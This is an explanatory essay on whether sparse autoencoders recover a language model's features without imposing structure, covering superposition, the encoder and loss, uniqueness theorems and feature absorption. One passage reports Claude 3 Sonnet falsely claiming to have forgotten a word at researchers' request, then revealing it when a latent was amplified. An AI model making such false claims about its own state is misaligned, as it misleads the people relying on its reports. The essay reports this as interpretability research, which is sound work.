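# Do sparse autoencoders reveal a model's features without imposing structure on them?

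## What a sparse autoencoder is and what is claimed for it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It learns to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each item will match something the larger network represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Arabic script. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to explain how the numbers inside a network produce its output. It descends from sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to break natural images into simple parts. Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels and no list of things to look for, so the method has a reputation for finding a network's features without deciding in advance what they look like, though whether it deserves this depends on what counts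 as deciding in advance.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so we can talk about directions in activation space and the angles between them. In some layers, each axis of the space corresponds to one neuron, a unit that applies a simple nonlinear function to its own input. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the axes have no special meaning.

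A *feature* is a property that the network itself represents. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts when a concept is present and causally affects what the network does with the concept. The definition doesn't specify the structure's shape, so a feature might be a straight direction or a curved surface.

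A network would be easiest to study if it had one feature for each neuron, but language models are mostly not like that. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and two hypotheses together offer an explanation.

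According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong form of the hypothesis applies this to every concept, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, while the weak form applies it only to some concepts. Barez and colleagues count the success of simple linear classifiers as support for the weak form, list several counterexamples to the strong form, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

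*Superposition* is the further hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these extra directions if few features are present at once, because the slight overlaps then rarely cause confusion. Under this hypothesis, a neuron would look polysemantic because many feature directions have a component along its axis.

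Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, though, since they can arise without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case. Suppose two features are stored at right angles, one on each neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features still do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron for a reason other than a shortage of dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

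### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If both hypotheses hold, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a list longer than the layer's width, and the problem is to work out the list from the activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presents learning a dictionary of directions as the natural next step for someone who accepts both hypotheses.

Write x for an activation with d numbers. The sparse autoencoder has M units, called *latents*, and M is usually much larger than d. Its *encoder* computes one value for each latent:

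z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Each row of the matrix E belongs to one latent and measures how far x points along that row. The vector b shifts the results, and the function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent is active when its value is above zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the columns together form the *dictionary*. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its value, adds the results, and adds a constant offset c. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers over a large stock of activations to reduce the loss:

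loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, the sum is the sparsity penalty, and the constant λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to error. Results are usually summarised with L0, the average number of latents active at once, and explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

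The goal is to keep the number of active latents low, but the penalty adds up their values instead (the L1 norm). This is because the count stays the same until a latent switches on or off, so it gives gradient descent, the usual training procedure, no slope to follow. The L1 penalty has two side effects. The autoencoder could lower it without changing the reconstruction by halving every value in z and doubling the length of every direction in D, so designers fix each length at one or build it into the penalty. The penalty also pushes values down even when the right latents are already active, which makes the reconstruction too weak. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it has motivated several newer designs.

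Common designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The ReLU type uses the L1 penalty just described. The TopK type keeps the k largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activations, so k is only an average and a complex activation can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own learned threshold and directly penalises the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient because the count has no useful gradient of its own. The Matryoshka type usually selects latents as BatchTopK does, but it also requires the first part of the dictionary, and each larger part containing it, to reconstruct the activation on its own.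 *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares all of these types except plain TopK, so even the original ReLU design is still in use.

The encoder is deliberately simple. Older dictionary learning methods run a new search for the best sparse description of each data point. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods but chose the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that an iterative search might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot read. One linear map followed by a ReLU is close to what a layer of the network can do. This argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that it has yet to be settled empirically.

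### Three features in a plane

A case with two dimensions shows what the extra latents are for. Shi and colleagues place three features at angles of 120 degrees, along the directions

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Let one feature be present at a time, with some strength t above zero. The activations then lie on three spokes.

Principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data, finds the perpendicular axes along which the data vary most. A plane has only two such axes, so the method cannot return three directions. If the three features are equally common and equally strong, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction, and any perpendicular pair of axes works as well as any other. Even if the first axis falls along w₁, the second and third features each need both axes to describe them. The two coordinates preserve every activation exactly, but they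 do not show that the data came from three features.

Suppose a dictionary has three latents with directions w₁, w₂ and w₃, and the encoder uses the same directions with no offset. When the first feature is present with strength t, the encoder computes t for the first latent and −t/2 for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves (t, 0, 0). Only the first latent is active, and its value is correct, so the reconstruction is exact. By symmetry, the same holds for the other two features.

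The example depends on sparsity and fails when features are present together. If the first two features are both present at strength t, the encoder returns (t/2, t/2, 0). These are the right latents at half their proper strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. The error comes from the encoder, because the dictionary could reconstruct this activation exactly with the values (t, t, 0). If all three features are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no encoder could distinguish this case from one in which no feature is present.

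The example also assumes that the right dictionary is already known. In practice, training has to find the directions from the activations alone. This is a harder problem, and it may or may not have a single solution.

### What the papers of 2023 claimed

Two papers that appeared within weeks of each other made the method popular. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU autoencoders on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They judged the latents with an existing automated test, in which a language model reads passages where a latent is active, writes a short description of it, and uses that description to predict the latent's values on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. On average, the latents scored higher than the model's own axes, random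 directions, principal components and independent components (directions chosen to be statistically independent).

The margin shrank with depth. By layer 4 the latents did about as well as independent components, and in the last layer they showed almost no advantage. Scores also varied between latents, from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one dictionary. In a second experiment, Cunningham and colleagues edited activations to change which name the model would supply at the end of a sentence about two people and a gift. Editing along the latents took fewer changes than editing along principal components to produce the same shift in output. They concluded that a "scalable, unsupervised method" can resolve superposition in language models.

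Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. Their main claim was that the latents are "significantly more monosemantic than neurons", meaning that each responds to one kind of thing. Their main example was a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron matched this latent. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose values correlated at 0.91 with those of the first. When the researchers held the latent at its highest observed value, the model's text visibly changed.

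This is good evidence that at least some latents track something definite and that the model's output depends on them. *Towards Monosemanticity* says that the Arabic latent and its companions were chosen because they were easy to check. It leaves open whether a network is really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although it takes the match between the two models as a hint that features exist beyond any single model. The 2023 claim was therefore mostly that latents are easier to interpret than neurons and than the output of older methods. The broader idea that the method works without prior structure has to be split into more specific claims before anyone can test it.

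### Three meanings of "without prior structure"

The phrase can mean that training uses no labels, that nobody chooses a list of concepts to look for, or that the method assumes nothing about the form features take. People easily confuse these meanings.

Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, because the loss uses only the activation, its reconstruction and the latent values. The usual contrast is with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to detect one chosen concept in activations from examples with and without the concept, which someone has to supply.

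Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts, for much the same reason. Nobody tells latent number 3,450 to respond to Arabic. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) presents this as the main attraction of dictionary learning, because nobody can list in advance every property that a model might represent. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they would not have thought to build a probe for. It was one of the latents active just before Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to have forgotten a word at their request, which it cannot do. When they raised that latent to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

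Choices about subject matter do enter before and after training. Someone first picks the text that produces the activations, and Templeton and colleagues used text with no images and no conversations in the format of a chat assistant. After training, a person or a language model names each latent in human vocabulary. Neither choice gives the training a target concept, so both readings of the phrase stand.

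A sparse autoencoder does make assumptions about the form of features, as its formulas show. Each latent contributes its value times one fixed direction, which suits a feature that lies along a single direction and varies only in strength. These contributions add together, and the values cannot be negative. The method also assumes that few latents are active at once and that a single linear map with a threshold is enough to determine which ones. Cunningham and colleagues went further and used the same matrix for the encoder and decoder, partly because this would "encode our expectation" that one direction both detects a feature and defines it.

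Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make the point exact by rewriting the loss in the terms of Bayesian statistics, where a prior is the probability one gives to each possible answer before seeing the data. To find the most probable latent values z for an activation x, one minimises

−log P(x | z) − log P(z).

The reconstruction error corresponds to the first term and the sparsity penalty to the second. For the ReLU type, the penalty λ Σᵢ zᵢ corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−λ Σᵢ zᵢ). Under this prior, before training on any activations, each latent's most likely value is zero, larger values are exponentially less likely, and the latents are independent of one another. The other types change the prior without removing it. A proof in *AbsTopK* (2025) links the ReLU type to the L1 penalty, and the JumpReLU and TopK types to a penalty on the number of active latents.

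Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) draw the strongest conclusion from this in *Projecting Assumptions*. They argue that each type of encoder suits features with one kind of geometry and tends to miss others, so the choice of encoder helps determine which features a researcher can find. Whether encoders miss this much in real networks is a question for experiment. It is hard to dispute that the method involves some assumption about the form of features, and the early papers did not deny it. Bricken and colleagues say they look for a sparse decomposition with more directions than neurons because they expect the features to have that structure.

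Templeton and colleagues support the method with an example from Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features such as "black has a piece here", but the model turned out to record whether a piece on a square belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. Templeton and colleagues remark that dictionary learning would not have started from the wrong concept, which seems right. However, the features that the researchers eventually found were still linear directions, the form that dictionary learning assumes. The example therefore supports the claim that the method doesn't need a list of concepts chosen in advance, but it doesn't test whether features always take that form.

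The main dispute is over that assumption. It matters in practice because a failure can go unnoticed. Shi and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder can still return a reconstruction when the network's features do not have the assumed form.

### What "expressive" means

Defenders of the method can reply that its assumptions are at least loose, because a wide dictionary can fit many different patterns. Their point is about the method's *expressiveness*, the extent to which it can represent many different decompositions of the same activations.

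*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) compares several methods that approximate a table of activations as a table of coefficients times a dictionary of directions. The methods differ in their constraints. K-means clustering uses exactly one dictionary entry for each activation. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in the coefficients or the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder allows directions at any angle, but limits how many coefficients can be nonzero and how the encoder computes them.

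For a layer of 512 neurons, the alternatives that matter most here compare as follows.

| Method | Directions available | What settles the directions | Exact descriptions of one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own neurons | 512 | the network's axes | one |
| Principal components | at most 512, all perpendicular | the variance of the activations | one |
| Probe | one for each labelled concept | the labels | none; it gives a score for its concept |
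| Wide dictionary | up to 131,072 in the work of Bricken and colleagues, at any angle | reconstruction error and sparsity | usually infinitely many |

An analyst who uses individual neurons has no freedom to choose directions. A probe has 513 adjustable numbers, one for each neuron and an offset. It can point in any direction, but its labels determine which one. Principal components can rotate only together, as a rigid set. The decoder of the widest dictionary has about 67 million adjustable numbers, and even the 4,096-latent version has more than 10²⁹ different sets of ten latents that could describe an activation. Such a dictionary takes far more compute to train than a probe.

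Using three latents for a two-dimensional plane makes the autoencoder more expressive, but it also requires an assumption about how to choose between descriptions of the same activation. Because the three directions add up to zero, adding the same amount s to all three latent values leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so (t, 0, 0) and (t + s, s, s) describe the same activation equally well. Two perpendicular axes would allow only one description. The reconstruction error is zero for all the three-latent descriptions, so another rule has to determine the choice. If latent values can't be negative, the L1 penalty is t + 3s, which is smallest when s is zero, so it favours the description with one active latent. A rule that allowed negative values and minimised the sum of the squared values would instead give (2t/3, −t/3, −t/3), which uses all three latents and reconstructs the activation just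 as exactly.

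## When a sparse decomposition has only one answer

In the example of the plane, the three directions were given. Training has to find them, which leaves much more freedom. Take any dictionary D with latent values z, and any invertible matrix R. Then

Dz = (DR⁻¹)(Rz),

so the dictionary DR⁻¹ with the values Rz gives exactly the same reconstructions. There are infinitely many choices of R, and the reconstruction error is the same for all of them.

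Sparsity rules out most of the other dictionaries. If z has ten nonzero values among 4,096, Rz will usually have thousands. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the only matrices that keep every sparse z equally sparse are those that reorder or rescale the latents. These changes are harmless because the order of the latents and the units of their values are arbitrary. But real activations do not contain every possible sparse combination of latents, so other dictionaries can still give equally sparse decompositions.

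### Features that always occur together

Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), and both are present on every input, with strengths a and b that vary independently. Each activation is then (a, b). A dictionary with directions along (2, −1) and (−1, 2) reproduces it exactly with the values (2a + b)/3 and (a + 2b)/3. Both values are always positive, so two latents are active on every input, just as with the true dictionary. The two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error and L0, but both directions in the second are wrong.

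An input on which only the first feature occurs would distinguish the two dictionaries. Its activation would be (a, 0), which the true dictionary describes with one latent and the wrong dictionary with two, at 2a/3 and a/3. If the features always occur together, more data will not distinguish the dictionaries. If their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, all the activations fall on one line, so the sparsest dictionary merges the two features into a single latent.

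A further assumption can single out one decomposition, but it may be the wrong one. When directions have length one, the L1 penalty is lowest for the pair with the smallest angle between them that still encloses all the activations. This is the true pair if a and b occur in every ratio. But if b always lies between a/2 and 2a, the penalty is lower for directions along (2, 1) and (1, 2), each of which mixes the two features.

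### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The problem is more general than sparse dictionaries. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied methods that try to learn a representation in which each number tracks one underlying factor of the data, such as the position of an object in an image. They proved that if two or more independent factors with continuous distributions generate the data, infinitely many transformations mix the factors completely, so that a change in one factor changes every output, yet leave the joint distribution unchanged. For example, two independent normal variables with equal variance, plotted in a plane, form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

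The original factors and the mixed ones therefore explain the data equally well. A method that uses only the data cannot determine which set is real, and if its output separates the factors in one set, it mixes those in the other.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that the task may still be possible, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They say the method needs an assumption that narrows down the possible answers, and the data must fit that assumption, or the method will settle on a wrong answer. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets, and found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

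Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to an ideal sparse autoencoder. The theorem allows nonlinear transformations, while a sparse autoencoder has a linear decoder. The proof also requires features to have continuous distributions, and a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs does not have one. But this exemption holds only if a language model's activations really are sparse linear combinations of features.

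### The classical conditions

Suppose every activation is a sum of at most k out of n feature directions. Hillar and Sommer give conditions under which only one dictionary of n directions, up to order and scale, can reproduce all the activations exactly using at most k directions for each. Any algorithm that finds such a dictionary has therefore found the original feature directions.

The codes have to be sparse enough and the directions different enough that no two combinations of k or fewer features produce the same activation. This means no group of 2k directions may contain one that is a weighted sum of the others. The three directions in the plane pass this test for k = 1 but fail it for k = 2, because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃. They are spread as widely as three directions in a plane can be, and Shi and colleagues use them to show that wide angles between pairs do not guarantee a single answer.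 The test allows negative values, which makes it stricter than it needs to be here. If values cannot be negative, every activation in the plane has only one description with at most two of the three directions.

A large dictionary has too many groups of directions for this check to be practical. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes two common substitutes. One measures the greatest similarity between any two directions. The other, the restricted isometry property, requires every sparse combination of directions to have about the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular. According to Shi and colleagues, when features far outnumber dimensions, the pairwise test can guarantee uniqueness only up to a number of active features on the order of the square root of the layer's width, or roughly 20 for 512 neurons.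 The restricted isometry property can guarantee uniqueness with more active features.

The data also need enough variety. With k = 1, one example of each feature is enough. Each example lies along one true direction, and the other dictionary must also represent it with a single direction, so the two directions are parallel. Two features cannot share a direction in the other dictionary, because their true directions would then be parallel. So the two dictionaries match one to one. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k features are enough. With 4,096 features and k = 10, that is about 4 × 10³⁰ activations, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but this theorem would not then guarantee a unique answer.

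A real autoencoder can't be expected to reconstruct its input exactly. Garfinkle and Hillar showed in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) that when reconstruction is only approximate, the answer is still unique under similar conditions, up to an error that depends on the noise. Part of the guarantee holds even if the learned dictionary has more directions than the true one.

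Even when there is only one answer, training may not find it. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. Such directions almost certainly pass the test for uniqueness. Yet the directions learned by an ordinary sparse autoencoder had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A modified design that puts the latents in a fixed order reached 0.81 on the same data, so the data contained enough information for a much better answer.

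### The most economical dictionary

The classical theorems compare dictionaries of a known size with a known number of active features. Nobody knows either number for a language model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare a wider range of dictionaries. They start from the postulate

f(x) = Az(x),

where x is an input text and f(x) is the model's activation for it. The matrix A holds M directions of length one, and z(x) lists the strengths of M features. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. A combination of up to 2K directions must also never come close to cancelling out. Peng and colleagues call these M features atomic, meaning that all the model's activations are built from them.

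Their first theorem needs one more condition, which they call richness. Every set of K features must occur together on some inputs, and their strengths must vary enough that the activations do not all fall into a few lower-dimensional slices. Now suppose that another dictionary, which also avoids near-cancellation, reproduces every activation exactly. Theorem 1 shows that it must be the same dictionary in a different order if any one of the following is true:

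- it has M directions and uses at most K at a time;
- it uses fewer than K at a time, whatever its size;
- it has fewer than M directions and uses fewer than 2K at a time.

The original dictionary fits neither of the last two descriptions, so no such dictionary exists. If K is 50, for example, a dictionary with even one fewer direction must use at least 100 directions on some input.

The proof is easiest to follow when K is 2 and both dictionaries have the same size. Each pair of features spans a plane. The second dictionary has finitely many pairs of directions, and the planes they span can cover a plane from the first dictionary only if one of them is the same plane. So each plane in the first dictionary is also a plane in the second. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. In the second dictionary, the same two planes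 meet along one of its directions, so that direction must also be feature 1. The argument identifies a feature from the different features it occurs with, so it cannot separate two features that always occur together.

Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". This lets them use one word instead of two, but when they see a tree on its own, they have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree".

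The richness condition is hard to satisfy in language. The features "this token is in Arabic script" and "this token is in Korean script" can never occur together, and a feature for dogs may never occur without one for animals. The theorem also assumes the postulate, and Peng and colleagues write that it "does not prove the existence of atomic features". They add that a sceptic could use the theorem against them, because if the answer is so rigidly fixed, it is odd that real sparse autoencoders give such different answers.

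### What the guarantee for small dictionaries is worth

Their reply is that real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature, and that different dictionaries hold different subsets. Theorem 2 says which features a small dictionary is sure to contain. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

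pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Recovery here means that some latent matches the feature closely, both in its direction and in the inputs on which it is active.

The proof compares a well-trained dictionary with one made of the m most common features, which would have an error of at most K times T(m). The trained dictionary can't do much worse, so it must accurately reconstruct most combinations that contain a common feature. Those combinations then isolate the feature, as in Theorem 1.

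The conditions differ from those of the first theorem. Every input has exactly K active features, and the learned dictionary may also use K features per input. Whenever one feature is present, any other given feature has at least some minimum chance of being absent. Features can therefore exclude each other, but one feature cannot imply another, a case covered by a third theorem. The features' strengths must vary smoothly, and the training error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

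To see what this guarantees, suppose that the frequency of features falls as a power law, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i². If M is much larger than m, T(m) is about 1/m on the same scale. The condition becomes 1/i² ≥ C/m, so the theorem covers the first √(m/C) features. With 10,000 latents and C = 1, that is 100 features, or 1% of the dictionary. With C = 100 it is 10. For a general exponent α above 1, the number grows as m raised to the power 1 − 1/α. Leaving out the constant factor gives:

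| Exponent α | 10,000 latents | 100,000 latents | 1,000,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 46 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 464 | 2,154 | 10,000 |

In every row, the guaranteed share of the dictionary shrinks as the dictionary grows. The low exponents may also be the realistic ones. Shi and colleagues report that token frequencies fall with an exponent near 1. Feature frequencies may behave differently, but if they fall as slowly, the guarantee covers almost none of the dictionary.

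The constant C weakens the guarantee further. Under the formula in the proof, C exceeds 10¹⁹ for K = 2, even with every other quantity at its most favourable value. At an exponent of 2, a dictionary would need more than 10¹⁹ latents before the theorem guaranteed a single feature. This number reflects the method of proof more than it reflects sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues describe the guarantee as fairly weak, and dictionaries in their simulations recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees. Theorem 2 is best read as a reason to expect dictionaries to recover common features first, not as a way to work out how many latents in a given dictionary to trust.

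### Narrower results for actual autoencoders

Theorem 2 also assumes that training comes close to the best possible sparse dictionary, and leaves open whether an encoder with one linear map and a threshold can do that. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, include the encoder in their analysis. In their model, each feature is present independently with the same small probability, and the autoencoder uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding, with no offset. As that probability goes to zero, almost every input has at most one active feature. They prove that in this limit there is only one best autoencoder, and that it recovers the features exactly.

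The proof also requires every pair of feature directions to be at least 90 degrees apart. A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions, so the result covers at most 1,024 features in a layer of 512 neurons, far fewer than superposition is supposed to allow.

When several features are present, the recovered values can be badly wrong, as they were in the plane. In an example from Cui and colleagues, three directions at the same angles have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. No method could have recovered the third feature, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. But a search for the sparsest description would still have found the second feature.

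Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask for less than the true features. They want two training runs on the same data to give nearly the same dictionary and the same latent values, up to order and sign. If two runs disagree, they cannot both have found the truth. They list three gaps between classical theory and sparse autoencoders:

- Classical theory allows negative values. Most sparse autoencoders do not, so a dictionary often contains a direction and its near opposite, a pair that the classical conditions forbid.
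- It is poorly understood whether learned dictionaries meet any condition that makes the latent values unique.
- The usual encoder may be too simple to find the right values even with the right dictionary.

A small example illustrates the second gap. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), ignoring their lengths. The activation (3, 3) is three times the first plus three times the second, and it is also the third plus the fourth. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents. Nelson and colleagues use this idea to prove that two autoencoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well, yet disagree about which latents are active. They don't prove that training produces such dictionaries.

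They also prove that two runs nearly agree if the error is low and the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations that actually occur. The proof again requires features that occur apart from one another and strengths that vary. When Nelson and colleagues checked the proof by computer, they found their original assumption about strengths too weak and had to replace it.

Nelson and colleagues compared matching directions from separate runs. On artificial data, the average similarity rose from 0.61 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder to 0.999 for a version that addressed all three gaps. Part of that gain came from the test's design, because the artificial features could take negative values. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average was 0.80 for the same version and 0.81 for the ordinary one. They suspect that the training process causes most of the remaining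 problem, but the result would look much the same if the activations did not fit the assumptions.

### What a user has to accept

Anyone who relies on these theorems to treat a latent as a feature must assume three things. The first is that activations are very nearly sums of a few fixed directions, yet the reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, which is a lot to attribute to noise. The second is that the number of latents allowed per input suits the number of features present. Peng and colleagues found some tolerance for error here in simulations, where they knew the right number, but nobody knows it for a language model. The third is that training came close to the best dictionary of its size.

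The conditions on the features themselves are harder to check. The features' directions must be different enough, and the features must occur apart often enough, but the user does not yet know what the features are. Nelson and colleagues test the learned dictionary instead, but they say that passing their test does not show that an autoencoder has recovered the true features. Peng and colleagues test their postulate indirectly through its predictions, for example by checking whether the same directions return in larger dictionaries.

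Even a unique answer would not prove the postulate. Nelson and colleagues picture the activations as a curved surface that the autoencoder covers with flat patches. Under their conditions, every training run would find nearly the same patches, and a researcher could mistake that agreement for evidence that the network is built from flat patches.

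## What the sparsity penalty favours

The conditions for a unique answer do not hold when one feature implies another, as "labrador" implies "dog" and the word "short" implies "starts with S". The broader feature is called the parent and the narrower one the child. The true pair of directions can reconstruct every activation exactly and still not have the lowest loss.

### A parent and a child

Let p and c, the directions of the parent and child, be perpendicular unit vectors. Each feature has strength 1 when present. The parent can occur alone, giving the activation p, but the child occurs only with the parent, giving p + c.

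A dictionary with the directions p and c describes p + c with the values 1 and 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A second dictionary keeps p but replaces c with (p + c)/√2, the unit vector halfway between them. This latent reconstructs p + c exactly with the value √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. For an input with the parent alone, the penalty is 1 in either dictionary. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss. It also has the lower L0, so a direct penalty on the number of active latents would favour it too.

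In the merged dictionary, the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present, which is called *feature absorption*. A researcher might label the parent latent "starts with S" after reading the passages where it is most active, and never notice that it misses "short". The usual encoder can easily produce this behaviour, because an encoder row of p − c gives the parent latent a value of 1 on p and 0 on p + c.

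A sparse autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by using one latent for two features that occur together. If each feature also occurs alone, the dictionary needs a third latent for the combination. But if one feature (the child) occurs only when the other (the parent) does, the combined latent replaces the child's, so the dictionary needs no extra latent.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the loss falls steadily as the child's latent takes in more of the parent's direction. In their proof, the final penalty is 1 rather than 1.41 because the merged direction can grow longer than 1. The conclusion still holds when its length is fixed at 1. If the child's direction takes in a share δ of the parent's, the penalty on p + c is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1.

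They also trained an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, absorption affected the latents for that pair but not the other two. By the calculation above, merging lowers the pair's average penalty only from 0.30 to 0.27, but that was enough to cause absorption.

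Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength varied slightly, its latent still activated alongside the child's, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent activated at 0.67 on inputs with both features. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, also showed absorption. It can have only a limited number of active latents, so merging the two features frees one that it can use to reduce reconstruction error.

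### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for the first letters of words and trained a probe for each letter. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for the model.

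One latent in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). But it did not activate on the word "short", where a latent for that particular word activated instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe direction as the first's, but its activation was about five times as high. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the first latent does when active.

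Zeroing the "short" latent weakened the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from that latent. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" feature on this word, even though the latent that seemed to represent it was off.

The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the parent latent is completely off and one other latent clearly dominates. It also stops at layer 17, because after that the model moves the letter information to another token.

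### Why one latent cannot depend on another

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives absorption from a more general rule. Dorrell leaves out the encoder and asks which directions and latent values can minimise the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty. If a small change to them lowers this loss, the dictionary is not optimal.

Take two latents with directions w₁ and w₂, values z₁ and z₂, and cosine similarity cos θ. Suppose latent 2 is active only while latent 1 is. For a small number ε, subtract εz₂ from z₁ and add εw₁ to w₂. The reconstruction stays the same:

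(z₁ − εz₂)w₁ + z₂(w₂ + εw₁) = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂.

The average penalty on latent 1 falls by ε times the average of z₂. The new direction of latent 2 is longer by about ε cos θ, so returning it to length one raises that latent's values in the same proportion. The net saving is

ε(1 − cos θ) × average z₂.

This is positive unless the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a latent that is active only when another latent is active.

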